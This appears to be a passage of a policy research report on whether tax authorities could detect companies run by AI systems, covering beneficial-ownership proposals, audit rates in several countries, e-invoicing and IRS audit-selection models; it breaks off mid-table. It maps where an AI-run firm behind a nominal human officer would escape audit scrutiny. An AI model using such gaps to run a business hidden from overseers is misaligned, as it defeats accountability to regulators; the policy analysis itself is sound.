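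### Looking for who benefits

Andres Knobel's May 2025 article for the Tax Justice Network starts from the same definition of a beneficial owner and asks whether it still makes sense when an AI system is in control. Knobel separates four cases:

1. A human controls the company but uses AI to invent a fake person and registers the company in that person's name.
2. A human controls the company and uses AI to automate its registration.
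3. A human registers the company but leaves control to an AI system.
4. An AI system registers the company and controls it.

The first two are variations on old problems, since a human is still in charge, but the other two are difficult. Knobel does not count simple automation among the difficult ones. Someone who writes a program to buy gold below one price and sell it above another still controls those decisions, having made them in advance. But if a founder with no technical background just pays for an AI service that then runs the company in ways nobody can predict, Knobel thinks it would be unreasonable to say the founder controls the company. The law could still treat the founder as the beneficial owner because of ownership alone.

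Knobel proposes adding a third element, benefit, to ownership and control. Anyone who gains financially from an AI-run company would count as a beneficial owner, even if they neither owned nor controlled it. Colombia already considers benefits such as a right to dividends. Knobel accepts that registers might need much more information under this proposal, including data on companies' assets, bank accounts and payments.

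Of the legal proposals, this one fits tax records best, because they already contain much of the information it needs. K-1s report income from pass-throughs, companies generally have to report the dividends they pay to individuals, and banks report interest. The IRS could use these records to list the likely beneficiaries of many firms without a new form.

The list would have gaps wherever it reached the same unclassifiable partners and circular ownership that stopped Cooper and colleagues. It could also be empty for a company that keeps its profits, which is ordinary. US C corporations retained $649 billion in 2014, according to Smith and colleagues. In Knobel's extreme case, where an AI system sets up a company that no human owns, the lack of dividends would not make the company stand out.

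Even a complete list would not show who controls a company. Companies A and B have the same owner, so the benefit test would identify that investor for both. This would help a court find somebody to pay for harm that Company B had caused, which is a large part of Knobel's purpose, but the tax authority could not use it to work out which of the two companies had an AI system in charge.

Knobel proposes a stricter rule in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an article in ACAMS Today for anti-money-laundering specialists. Every company would need at least one human who accepts liability for it, and that person would have to pass verification when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. Ideally, the person would live in the country and prove their identity face to face. They could then be held to account, but they could still be a nominal officer who leaves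 all the decisions to software.

### Registering AI-run companies

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes giving AI-run companies their own legal form to make them visible. The proposal starts from two problems. The "thin" problem is connecting whatever an AI system does to a human who is responsible for it. The "thick" problem is telling AI agents apart, which is difficult because they can copy themselves, merge and disappear. If no one can tell which agent did something, the law can't penalize the right one.

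An "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a proposed type of company that identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. Like any corporation, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an act would legally count as the company's only if it was done with that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other AI systems.

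The certificate would solve the thin problem fairly directly, because every valid act would lead back to a company with known owners. For the thick problem, the proposal relies on incentives. An AI manager that needed the company's money and computing power for its goals would have a reason to share control only with systems with the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. The proposal predicts that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent that responds to fines and lawsuits. This prediction is about companies that don't exist yet, and it assumes that AI managers would be good at judging one another's goals.

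Existing tax records already connect most partnerships and S corporations to their owners, but they contain almost nothing that would help identify the AI systems running a company. For example, a return can't show whether one AI system ran a company all year or 50 different ones did.

If A-corps did exist, and their register included taxpayer numbers, the tax authority could identify these AI-run companies before opening their returns by matching the register against its own records. This wouldn't work for firms that don't register. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware law requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, so an AI-run firm that stayed an ordinary Delaware corporation would have human directors on paper. They argue that voluntary adoption won't be enough and discuss legal mandates. But before anyone could enforce a mandate against an ordinary-looking corporation,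 they would have to discover that an AI system was running it.

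## How often does the IRS audit corporations and partnerships?

For tax year 2021, the IRS audited 0.4% of corporations other than S corporations, 0.1% of partnerships and 0.1% of S corporations. So it rarely uses its best opportunity to find out who runs a firm, because an auditor can ask questions that aren't on the tax return.

The usual three-year limit has passed for tax year 2021, so these rates should not change much. The IRS counted 5,190 partnership audits for that tax year in its *Data Book, 2024* and 5,248 in the 2025 edition.

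### Audit rates by size and type of firm

Among corporations, the rate depends heavily on total assets:

| Total assets | Returns filed, tax year 2021 | Audit rate, 2014 | Audit rate, 2017 | Audit rate, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balance sheet | 331,115 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Under $250,000 | 632,014 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $250,000 to $1 million | 278,878 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 176,971 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
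| $5 million to $10 million | 37,760 | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| $10 million to $50 million | 42,316 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| $50 million to $100 million | 8,835 | 14.4% | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| $100 million to $250 million | 7,394 | 16.5% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| $250 million to $500 million | 3,729 | 18.6% | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| $500 million to $1 billion | 2,448 | 22.5% | 13.4% | 2.3% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 2,973 | 31.5% | 20.5% | 5.7% |
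| $5 billion to $20 billion | 932 | 48.7% | 38.5% | 18.5% |
| $20 billion or more | 512 | 70.7% | 64.2% | 35.9% |
| All, including cooperatives and foreign filers | 1,557,525 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

About 94% of these corporations have less than $10 million in assets or file no balance sheet. The IRS audited 0.3% of them for tax year 2021. The audit rate doesn't rise steadily with size. Companies with $250 million to $500 million in assets had a lower rate than companies half as large, and the IRS doesn't explain why.

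The IRS groups corporations by their assets rather than their receipts. Company B, the hypothetical AI-run firm with $2.4 million of receipts, rents its computing from a cloud provider and might own very little. If it had $800,000 in assets, it would be in a group with an audit rate of 0.5%. If it had $200,000, its group's rate would be 0.2%.

The IRS doesn't publish a separate audit rate for LLCs whose income goes on the owner's personal return. For tax year 2021, it audited 0.3% of all individual returns, and 0.9% of those reporting income of $1 million to $5 million before subtracting losses.

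The IRS also audits businesses' employment tax returns. It closed 31,268 of these audits in fiscal 2025, more than twice the 15,101 income tax audits of corporations, S corporations and partnerships combined. A firm that pays no wages generally has no employment tax return to audit, so an AI-run firm would face this kind of audit only if it had someone on its payroll.

### The decline since 2010

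Audit rates used to be much higher. As of fiscal 2019, the IRS had audited 0.97% of corporation returns for tax years 2010 to 2018. As of fiscal 2025, it had audited 0.57% of corporation returns for tax years 2015 to 2023. The comparison is reasonably fair because each figure covers nine tax years, including recent ones whose audits had barely begun.

The IRS rounds its published rates to one decimal place, which hides most of the movement among pass-throughs. Dividing its audit counts by its filing counts gives a finer picture:

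| Tax year | Corporations (except S corporations) | S corporations | Partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.07% | 0.28% | 0.29% |
| 2015 | 0.97% | 0.22% | 0.23% |
| 2016 | 0.91% | 0.23% | 0.21% |
| 2017 | 0.66% | 0.17% | 0.13% |
| 2018 | 0.59% | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| 2019 | 0.46% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| 2020 | 0.67% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 2021 | 0.40% | 0.13% | 0.12% |

Corporations filed about 4% fewer returns for tax year 2021 than for 2014, but the number of audits fell by 64%, so growth in filings can't explain the decline in their audit rate. Partnerships filed about 24% more returns, while the number of audits roughly halved.

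The corporate rate rose for tax year 2020 mainly because the IRS audited more small companies. For instance, it audited about 2,900 companies with $250,000 to $1 million in assets, compared with about 1,400 for the year before.

The fall from 70.7% to 35.9% among the largest companies probably overstates the change. The IRS often adds audits of these companies long after the usual three years. Between September 2024 and September 2025, their audit rate for tax year 2017 rose from 60.9% to 64.2%, so the 2021 rate is likely to rise too.

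The audit rate for companies with $10 million to $50 million in assets is a partial exception to the decline. It fell to 0.7% for tax year 2020, then rose to 1.1% for 2021 and has already reached 1.5% for 2022.

### Large partnerships

Audit rates have fallen most steeply among large partnerships. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reports in *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) that the audit rate for partnerships with at least $10 million in assets fell from 2.7% for tax year 2011 to under 0.1% for tax year 2023. The number of returns these partnerships filed rose from 140,577 to 334,686 over the same period.

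The 2023 rate could still rise. But the rate was already about 0.1% for tax year 2019, so most of the decline is real and happened well before the recent job cuts.

The audit rate fell partly because there were more filings and partly because the IRS did fewer audits. A rate of 2.7% in 2011 means about 3,800 audits. If the IRS had done the same number for 2023, the rate would have been 1.1%.

The IRS audits corporations far more often than partnerships of similar size. For tax year 2019, it audited about 3.5% of corporations with at least $10 million in assets, compared with 0.1% of partnerships. A firm's legal form can therefore affect its chance of an audit as much as its size does, even if the same person or AI system would run it under either form.

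### Money and staff

The IRS lost more than a third of its revenue agents between fiscal 2010 and 2019. In August 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act gave the agency $79.4 billion on top of its annual budget, partly for audits of large partnerships and corporations. With that money, the IRS expected to raise the audit rate for large partnerships from 0.1% for tax year 2019 to 1.0% for 2026.

Congress later took back most of the money:

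| Law | Amount rescinded |
|---|---|
| Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 | $1.4 billion |
| Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024 | $20.2 billion |
| Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025 | $20.2 billion |
| Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 | $11.7 billion |

About $26 billion was left after the cut, which included $41.8 billion from enforcement. The IRS had used up its remaining enforcement money from the 2022 law by the end of December 2025, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), an account of a later TIGTA report. The IRS spent $7.2 billion on enforcement in fiscal 2025 and is estimated to spend $5.1 billion in fiscal 2026.

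The IRS hired while the extra money lasted, and it had 10,736 revenue agents in September 2024. A year later it had 8,609, almost the same as in 2019. That is a net drop of about 20%, allowing for new hires. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* gives a larger loss, about 33%, but it counts departures without subtracting new hires and covers a somewhat different period.

The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reported that the job cuts soon led the IRS division that handles small businesses and self-employed people to pause new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September. Officials told TIGTA that they did not know what resources they would have.

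But the cuts explain only a small part of the fall in new partnership audits. The IRS started 6,709 in fiscal 2023, 2,285 in fiscal 2024 and 1,589 in fiscal 2025. Most of the drop came in fiscal 2024, when the IRS was still adding staff, so more money and more examiners did not increase partnership audits within two years. TIGTA attributed the drop partly to a reorganization, staff moving between jobs and delays in training.

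### Tax years after 2021

Because the rates for tax years 2022 and 2023 are still incomplete, it is fairer to compare tax years at the same age. By September 2025, tax year 2022 was as old as tax year 2021 had been in September 2024, and the two editions of the Data Book give the number of audits, closed and open, at those dates:

| Type of return | Audits for tax year 2021, by September 2024 | Audits for tax year 2022, by September 2025 | Change |
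|---|---|---|---|
| Corporation (except S corporations) | 5,916 | 5,170 | −13% |
| S corporation | 6,295 | 2,424 | −61% |
| Partnership | 5,190 | 1,611 | −69% |

By September 2025, the IRS had opened 41% fewer corporate audits for tax year 2023 than it had opened for tax year 2022 by September 2024. Audits fell 35% for S corporations and 39% for partnerships.

The number of partnership audits for tax year 2022 may not rise much. TIGTA notes that the IRS usually won't start an audit with less than 12 months left on the time limit. For a 2022 partnership return filed in September 2023, that point came in September 2025. Without many late additions, the partnership audit rate for tax year 2022 would end up near 0.04%, about a third of the 2021 rate.

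The IRS therefore seems to have audited partnership returns from tax year 2021 somewhat more than usual, probably because they were recent when it started those 6,709 audits in fiscal 2023. The official rate of 0.1% is the best settled figure, but it may be too high for a partnership filing today.

### What the audits bring in

Although audit rates are low, the IRS closed 7,495 corporate audits in fiscal 2025 and proposed $12.0 billion in additional tax. About $8.6 billion of that, or 72%, came from 281 audits of companies with at least $20 billion in assets.

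That is an average of about $31 million per audit. By comparison, 572 audits of companies with $1 million to $5 million in assets led to $56 million of proposed tax, or about $98,000 each. Large audits take much more work, so the return on an examiner's time differs less than these averages do. Still, an agency short of examiners has good reason to send them to the largest companies.

Despite the smaller workforce, the average for large corporations was similar to the averages for fiscal 2021 and 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate audits remain high impact despite lower audit counts* (2026), a law firm's analysis. The total was lower than in fiscal 2024, when 8,279 corporate audits led to $15.2 billion of proposed tax.

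Much of the proposed tax may never reach the Treasury. The largest companies disagreed with about $7.4 billion of the $8.6 billion in tax proposed for them, and they can appeal. Auditors can also recommend refunds, and in fiscal 2025 they did so in 761 corporate audits, for a total of $7.8 billion.

Taxgirl reports that IRS collections from audits of all kinds of taxpayers fell from $10.0 billion in fiscal 2024 to $6.5 billion in fiscal 2025. Some audits take years to close, so the full effect of starting fewer audits is probably still to come.

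Concentrating audits on large companies makes sense for raising revenue, but it does little to help the IRS discover who runs small firms. An AI-run firm with modest assets would be among the businesses whose audits typically bring in the least revenue.

### How many audits change nothing

The IRS and TIGTA report very different rates of partnership audits that end without any adjustment. In the 2025 Data Book, the IRS counts 3,845 closed partnership audits for tax year 2021, of which 3,405, or 89%, were no-change audits. TIGTA gives a no-change rate of 47% for the same tax year, up from 44% for tax year 2014.

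TIGTA worked from the 2024 Data Book, when the IRS had closed 2,677 of these audits and had another 2,513 open. There were 2,456 no-change audits. TIGTA's figure matches a calculation that includes the open audits:

no-change audits ÷ (closed + open audits) = 2,456 ÷ 5,190 = 47%

no-change audits ÷ closed audits = 2,456 ÷ 2,677 = 92%

Including open audits makes the no-change rate too low, because some of them will end without a change. Leaving them out probably makes it too high, because no-change audits tend to close first. By September 2025, many more audits had closed, and TIGTA's method would have given about 65% instead of 47%. That is the share of partnership audits for that tax year that would have changed nothing even if every audit still open led to an adjustment.

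The no-change rate for partnership audits has risen sharply since tax year 2014, although TIGTA's figures make it look almost flat. Among closed audits, the rate was 45% for 2014 and 39% for 2017, then rose to 62% for 2018, 73% for 2019, 83% for 2020 and 89% for 2021. Some of the later rise will disappear as slower audits close.

The jump coincides with the central audit rules, which took effect for tax year 2018 and let the IRS adjust most partnerships without auditing each partner. TIGTA had already reported in 2022 that no-change rates under the new rules were high. The published tables don't show whether examiners are finding less or whether the new rules have affected which cases the IRS closes without an adjustment.

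The IRS has so far done no better with an effort aimed at 82 of the largest partnerships, which it picked with the help of an AI model. By the end of December 2025, it had closed 36 of these cases, 33 of them with no change. Another 43 were still open and may turn out differently.

Other businesses are more likely to have their returns adjusted. For tax year 2021, 37% of closed corporate audits and 48% of closed S corporation audits ended with no change.

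The IRS rarely corrects a business return through an audit. By September 2025, it had closed audits with changes to about 3,100 corporate returns for tax year 2021, or one in 500, and to 440 partnership returns, or about one in 10,000.

### The chance of an audit over ten years

A firm files every year, so its chance of being audited at least once grows with time. If the IRS chose returns at random, and each year's choice were independent of the others, the chance would be:

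chance of at least one audit in ten years = 1 − (1 − annual audit rate)¹⁰

A partnership with an annual audit rate of 0.1% has a 0.999 chance of avoiding an audit in any one year. Its chance of avoiding one for ten years is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 0.99, which leaves about a 1% chance of at least one audit.

| Type of firm | Annual audit rate | Chance of at least one audit in ten years |
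|---|---|---|
| Partnership, at the possible tax year 2022 rate | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Partnership | 0.1% | 1% |
| Corporation with $1 million to $5 million in assets | 0.5% | 5% |
| Corporation with $10 million to $50 million in assets | 1.1% | 10% |
| Corporation with $20 billion or more in assets | 35.9% | 99% |

Neither assumption is quite true. When the IRS audits one return, it may also examine the same firm's returns for nearby years, and it counts each year separately, so fewer firms get audited than you would expect from the annual rates. If every partnership audit covered two years, for example, the ten-year chance of an audit would be about 0.5% rather than 1%.

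The IRS also doesn't pick most returns at random, so a firm's chance of an audit could be much higher than its group's average if its return is unusual, and lower if its return is ordinary. Audit rates may also change over a decade, as they did over the last one.

If there were thousands of AI-run firms, IRS examiners would probably come across some of them, even though most would go ten years without an audit. If 1,000 AI-run partnerships each filed for ten years at the 0.1% rate, the IRS would audit about ten of them at least once. Over the same period, it would audit about 49 of 1,000 AI-run corporations with $1 million to $5 million in assets.

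## How often are companies audited in other countries?

Germany and Japan, like the United States, audit large companies much more often than small ones, but small firms in both countries are more likely to be audited than those in the United States. An audit rate is harder to calculate for Britain because HMRC's main count covers all kinds of taxpayers and many kinds of checks. Tax authorities also check firms in ways that don't count as audits. Some stay in constant contact with their largest companies, and almost half require at least some firms to send them invoice data electronically.

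### Audit rates in Germany and Japan

In 2024, German tax offices completed audits of 147,168 businesses, or 1.7% of the 8.8 million that the law allowed them to audit. These figures come from the Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), a written answer from the federal government to members of parliament. The rate depends heavily on size:

| Size class | Businesses | Audited in 2024 | Audit rate | Extra tax per audit |
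|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 105,605 | 31,210 | 29.6% | €242,000 |
| Medium | 169,330 | 31,300 | 18.5% | €34,000 |
| Small | 1,075,070 | 28,501 | 2.7% | €24,000 |
| Smallest | 7,482,702 | 49,753 | 0.7% | €23,000 |

At these rates, tax offices would audit a large business every three or four years, a small one every 38 years and one of the smallest every 150 years. If they chose at random, a small business would have about a 24% chance of at least one audit in ten years, and one of the smallest about 6%. The same calculation gives 5% for an American corporation with $1 million to $5 million in assets.

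A German firm's size class depends on its turnover or its taxable profit, and the thresholds vary by industry. Company B, the hypothetical AI-run firm, has a taxable profit of $1 million, which could put it in a higher class in Germany than its sales alone would.

The German rates cover 8.8 million businesses, which include sole traders, farmers and freelancers as well as companies. Germany had about 1.27 million GmbHs, its standard type of private company, at the end of 2019, so the 0.7% rate for the smallest class may mostly reflect how often tax offices audit people who work for themselves.

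German audits also usually cover several years at once. *Neue Schwellenwerte für Großbetriebe nach der BpO* (RAW-Partner, 2026) explains that the audit regulations set no fixed number of audits for each size class. But under the 2000 version of the regulations, each audit of a large business should start where the last one stopped, and an audit of any other business should normally cover no more than three years. If a typical audit covers three years, the 29.6% rate means that auditors eventually look at almost nine in ten of a large business's tax years.

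The IRS counts each tax year as a separate audit, so German rates are comparable with American ones only after roughly tripling them. On that basis, German tax offices examine about 2% of tax years even in the smallest class.

In July 2026, the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, voted on a replacement for the regulations, according to WTS's *Tax Weekly Ausgabe 22/2026* (2026). One stated aim of the government's proposal is to speed up audits, according to the Bundesrat's *Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift der Bundesregierung für die Außenprüfung* (2026).

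Japanese officials carried out about 54,000 field examinations of companies in the year to June 2025, 7.4% fewer than the year before, according to the National Tax Agency's *令和６事務年度 法人税等の調査事績の概要* (2025). The agency doesn't give the total number of companies for that year. One of its older policy papers, *調査課の事務運営方針等*, puts the total at about 3.1 million in June 2018, which would make the examination rate about 1.7%.

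This estimate is rough because it divides a 2025 figure by a 2018 one, but data from the Sapporo region are consistent with it. Officials there examined 2,286 companies in the year to June 2024, according to the National Tax Agency's regional summary, *法人税の調査事績の概要*. The agency received 123,280 corporate tax returns in the region for fiscal 2023, so the regional rate was about 1.9%.

Specialist divisions examine Japanese companies with at least ¥100 million of capital and all foreign companies. This group had 32,053 companies in 2018, and the divisions examined 1,723 in the latest year, or about 5%. That is three times the rate for other companies. The gap is much narrower than in Germany, probably in part because the group is so broad. The capital threshold is less than $1 million, and the group includes foreign companies of any size.

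The agency also examined 2,089 companies that had not filed a corporate tax return, 18% more than the year before. In one example, the agency wrote repeatedly to ask whether a company was in business, and the company ignored the letters. Officials saw that it kept updating its social media, watched customers go in and out of its shop, and then found large sums moving through its bank account. An AI-run firm without a shop would leave fewer such traces, but it would still need some way to take payments.

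### What counts as an audit

Germany's official audit rate of 1.7% would almost double under a broader definition. The rate covers only general business audits, but German law recognizes several kinds of "external audit", as Arnd Weißgerber of the Bavarian finance ministry explains in *Grundfragen und aktuelle Entwicklungen der Betriebsprüfung* (2025). In 2024, tax offices also did 69,199 payroll tax audits and 63,733 special VAT audits. Including those gives 3.2 audits for every 100 businesses, though some businesses had more than one.

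German officials can also make shorter inspection visits to check a firm's VAT, payroll or cash registers. They made about 80,000 such visits in 2024, and adding them would bring the total to 4.1 checks for every 100 businesses. A visit can turn into a full audit if the official finds a problem.

Japan's rate depends just as much on what counts as an audit. Besides the 54,000 field examinations, the National Tax Agency made 85,000 "simple contacts" about corporate and consumption tax. Officials make these by letter, by telephone or by inviting somebody to the tax office, usually about a suspected minor error or a missing return. Counting both would raise the rate from about 1.7% to about 4.5%.

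HMRC carried out 306,000 compliance checks in the year to March 2026, down from 333,000 the year before and 361,000 before the pandemic, according to TaxWatch's *The best spent money in Whitehall?* (2026). The term is broad. TaxWatch describes a compliance check as HMRC's initial inquiry into a tax return or tax credit claim after its systems identify a possible error. Many of the taxpayers checked are individuals, so the total can't be used to calculate an audit rate for British companies.

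HMRC made 110,300 VAT checks in the year to March 2025, including 11,894 on medium and large businesses, according to a freedom of information response reported by The Accountant, a trade publication. The figures don't count small companies separately.

British small businesses probably face few thorough examinations. TaxWatch reports that HMRC examined 337 returns, from a population of more than 5 million, to estimate how much tax small businesses fail to pay. HMRC also has an incentive to concentrate on large firms, because it spends about 7 pence to recover or protect each pound of tax from small businesses and 2 pence for large ones.

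International comparisons are better at showing what audits find than how many firms they reach. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 tax administrations, reports that about 60% of audits led to an adjustment in 2023, on average across the 40 that supplied figures. The type of audit makes a large difference. In 2014, the average was 79% for comprehensive audits but 52% for desk audits, which officials do without visiting the taxpayer. (The two averages cover different sets of countries.)

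A country that counts desk audits can report a higher audit rate and a lower adjustment rate than one that counts only visits, even if both have the same number of examiners in the field. Visits matter more for finding out who runs a firm, because a desk audit of one deduction may never involve a question about management.

### Continuous review of the largest companies

The annual audit rate matters less for very large companies because some tax authorities monitor them almost continuously. About 86% of the administrations in the OECD's survey have an office or programme for large taxpayers. On average, these programmes manage 2.7% of corporate taxpayers but account for 44% of the revenue the administration collects.

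HMRC's large business directorate covers about 2,000 groups, mostly with UK turnover above £200 million. It is investigating about half of them at any one time, according to *Taxing large businesses* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The share investigated at some point during a year must be at least as high. The one-half figure is not comparable with a German or American rate, because each group contains about 50 entities on average, and those rates would count many of them separately.

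HMRC assigns each group a customer compliance manager, an official who gets to know the business and discusses tax questions with it as they arise. The directorate has about 2,500 full-time staff, more than one for each group. They review each group's risks regularly and open an investigation, or "intervention", when they find an issue. Interventions that closed in the year to March 2025 lasted 17 months on average, and 30% brought in no extra tax.

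Companies' own disclosures led to 33% of the interventions that HMRC opened that year, while its regular risk reviews led to 19%. HMRC relies on contact with people partly because bulk data profiling, in which software searches many taxpayers' records for signs of error, works less well on complicated corporate groups. For most other taxpayers, HMRC bases most of its compliance work on profiling.

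An AI-run firm with turnover above £200 million would probably deal with the same official for years. The official might become suspicious if nobody at the company could explain why it had bought a competitor or closed a factory. But a firm of that size could employ a tax department, whose staff could answer tax questions accurately without making any of the firm's main decisions.

HMRC is considering whether to assign these managers to some mid-sized businesses too. Between 2019 and 2025, however, it moved 290 businesses out of the directorate and only 110 in.

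Australia has a similar programme, called Justified Trust, for its 1,000 largest public and multinational businesses. Officials review a company to check that it is paying the right tax, then write a detailed report with findings and recommendations. The OECD describes a new AI tool that extracts information from hundreds of these reports and makes them searchable, so that officials can find companies with similar issues. If one reviewer recorded that software was making a company's decisions, a colleague could search for other cases, but would find only those that reviewers had written down.

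### Electronic invoicing

Small firms rarely get a compliance manager, but in many countries they send the tax authority details of their sales. About 47% of the administrations in the OECD's survey require certain taxpayers to use electronic invoices that transfer data to the authority. About 53% receive data from devices that record sales, such as cash registers or taxi meters. Of those, 61% get data from cash registers automatically.

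Italy has one of the broadest systems. Since 2019, most Italian businesses have had to send their domestic invoices through a government platform, the Sistema di Interscambio. Suppose an Italian AI-run firm sells a market research report to another Italian company for €10,000 plus 22% VAT:

1. The firm's billing software puts the invoice into a standard file, with €2,200 of VAT and a total of €12,200.
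2. The firm, or a service provider acting for it, sends the file to the platform, normally within 12 days of the sale.
3. The platform checks the file for missing entries, invalid VAT numbers, VAT that doesn't match the rate, and duplicates. If the file fails, the platform rejects it, and the firm has not legally issued an invoice.
4. The platform delivers the accepted invoice to the buyer and sends the firm a receipt.
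5. The revenue agency keeps the data and can compare it with the VAT returns of both companies.

No human has to take part in any of these steps. An invoice to a private customer doesn't need a signature, so the file can contain even less about the people behind a firm than a tax return does. It can record the following:

| Part of the file | What it records |
|---|---|
| Seller | Name, address, VAT number and tax regime; for a company, also its registration number, share capital and whether it has one shareholder or several |
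| Buyer | Name, address and tax number |
| Invoice | Type, number, date, currency and total |
| Each item | Description, quantity, price and VAT rate |
| Payment | Method, due date and bank account |
| Sender | Who sent the file, and whether the buyer or a third party issued the invoice for the seller |

The file doesn't record who decided to make the sale or who set the price. The shareholder entry records ownership. The entry for a third-party issuer comes closest, but it identifies whoever produced the invoice, often an accountant or billing company. If an AI system issued the invoice, the file could name only the firm that used it or the company that provided it, because an AI system has no tax number.

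The Italian Revenue Agency can combine invoices with other records. According to the OECD, the agency's TaxnetVA tool draws businesses as points and their relationships as lines to help officials spot chains of companies that commit VAT fraud. The lines can carry information about transactions, shareholdings and "corporate role", so an official could see that the same person was a director of several companies that traded with each other. For an AI-run firm, the tool would show the nominal officer.

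India uses a similar method for businesses with turnover above a threshold. The seller uploads the invoice data to a government-approved portal, which checks it and returns a unique reference number and a code that the buyer can scan. The European Union plans to require electronic invoices and digital reporting for sales between businesses in different member states from July 2030. According to the German tax newsletter *Umsatzsteuer Ausgabe 2/2025* (2025), the aims of this reform, called "VAT in the Digital Age", include making the VAT system simpler, more uniform and harder to defraud.

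Under these systems, an AI-run firm's purchases could reveal more about it than its sales. Company B's American tax return might show a single $900,000 figure for cloud and AI services. If B and its suppliers were Italian, the revenue agency would have every supplier's invoices, with dates, amounts and descriptions. Most of the descriptions wouldn't distinguish B from Company A, whose suppliers could write the same ones. But if a supplier billed B for "AI management of company operations", that invoice would be direct evidence that an AI was running the firm.

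Tax authorities already have software that can read such descriptions. Thailand's tax authority uses language processing to sort electronic invoices into personal and business spending, which helps it find businesses that have not registered for tax. The same technique could pick out firms that pay for AI management, though a description would not prove that the AI made the main decisions. None of the uses the OECD describes involves looking for a firm's Controller.

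## How are returns chosen for audit, and what would make an AI-run firm stand out?

An audit takes an examiner's time, so the IRS tries to choose returns that are likely to be wrong. It scores returns by computer, compares them with reports from banks and customers, checks returns connected to taxpayers it is already auditing, and acts on tips. It also audits some returns for research. Nearly all of these methods are meant to find unpaid tax, so an AI-run firm would stand out mainly if its figures or paperwork resembled those of a firm that owes more tax than it reported.

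### Scores based on past audits

Since 1969, the IRS has used a formula called DIF to estimate which income tax returns are most worth auditing. This is roughly how it works, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025):

1. Under its National Research Program, the IRS audits a sample of returns that represents a whole group of taxpayers.
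2. Statisticians use the results to work out which combinations of entries separate the returns that needed correcting from the rest.
3. A computer applies the formula to new returns. A higher score means that an audit is more likely to be worthwhile.
4. Employees called classifiers start with the highest scores. They decide which items to audit, if any, and what type of examiner should do it.

DIF produced about 29% of the field audits that the IRS's small business division closed in fiscal 2023, though the share varies widely from year to year.

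The formula can reflect only what examiners recorded, which is mostly changes in tax. An AI-run firm would get a high score if its return resembled the returns that needed correcting. Otherwise, the formula would not single it out, because neither the return nor the audit results contain an entry for who manages the firm.

An AI-run firm whose return looks ordinary could still be chosen for a research audit, since a representative sample has to include ordinary returns. The IRS has also tried using AI to choose these cases in a pilot program. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the IRS for not finishing its documentation of how the models worked.

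### Comparing each line with the rest of the return

The IRS has also built models that don't need past audits. One of them, the Line Anomaly Recommender, has scored the returns of corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets since March 2021. It estimates the amount on each line of a return from the other lines, then calculates the line's risk score from the gap between that estimate and the reported amount. It also scores the return as a whole.

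This is the IRS method most likely to flag an AI-run firm, because a return only has to be unusual to score highly. Company B, the hypothetical AI-run firm, is too small for this method, but suppose it grew to $12 million in assets and $20 million in receipts and still had no employees. If similar companies usually paid $4 million in wages, B's lack of wages would be a large anomaly.

But TIGTA reports that a human classifier reviews the model's output without seeing the scores. The classifier reviewing B's return would have to notice the missing wages and think them worth an audit. A company that doesn't deduct $4 million of wages pays $840,000 more tax than one that does, so there is no obvious tax to recover. An unusually large bill for cloud and AI services would be a better reason to audit B, because deducting it lowers B's tax. If B had the invoices and the expense was genuine, the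 IRS would allow the deduction.

The IRS also uses the model for a limited purpose, which is to find training cases for new examiners. It replaced an older model, and nearly half of the audits that model produced in fiscal 2015 to 2018 ended with no change. The IRS tested the new model against past audit results before using it, but has no specific data on the results of the audits that followed. TIGTA found that the agency had no adequate process for checking whether its AI models did better than the methods they replaced.

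A similar model covers individual returns, which include the income of most LLCs with one individual owner. It takes over the classifiers' work on returns that DIF has already selected, and sends the examiner the three items that look most suspicious. The IRS had found that different classifiers made different choices when given the same returns.

The IRS has tested another model that would choose individual returns for audit. In the pilot, it would have brought in more tax per hour of an examiner's time, but more of the audits would have ended with no change. That may sound contradictory, but it can easily happen if a model favors large errors over likely ones:

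expected extra tax = chance of a change × average size of the change

Auditing a return with an 80% chance of a $2,000 correction yields an average correction of $1,600. Auditing one with a 20% chance of a $30,000 correction yields an average of $6,000, even though four out of five such audits would find nothing. As of TIGTA's 2025 report, the IRS had not decided whether to use the model.

Selection models can also single out a group of people by accident. According to FedScoop, IRS research found racial disparities in audits of individuals and identified unintentional bias in the algorithms as a possible cause, partly because some models were outdated. Byrnes, a law professor, writes in the lecture notes *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Tax Authority Auditing* (2026) that an algorithm can create a racial disparity without using race as an input.

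AI-run firms could be over-selected in the same way. If they tended to have unusual cost patterns, a model might select many of their returns for audit even though nobody had designed it to. Nothing on those returns would show the IRS which ones came from AI-run firms.

### The partnership model

For the very largest partnerships, the IRS combined machine learning with specialists' knowledge. Tax experts identified types of domestic and international transactions that they considered risky, and the IRS built these into a model. The model also searched for outliers, such as expenses that were high compared with those of other partnerships. TIGTA gives the numbers for tax year 2021:

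| Stage | Returns |
|---|---|
| Partnerships with over $10 million in assets that the model analyzed | 282,884 |
| Largest partnerships considered for audit | 1,617 |
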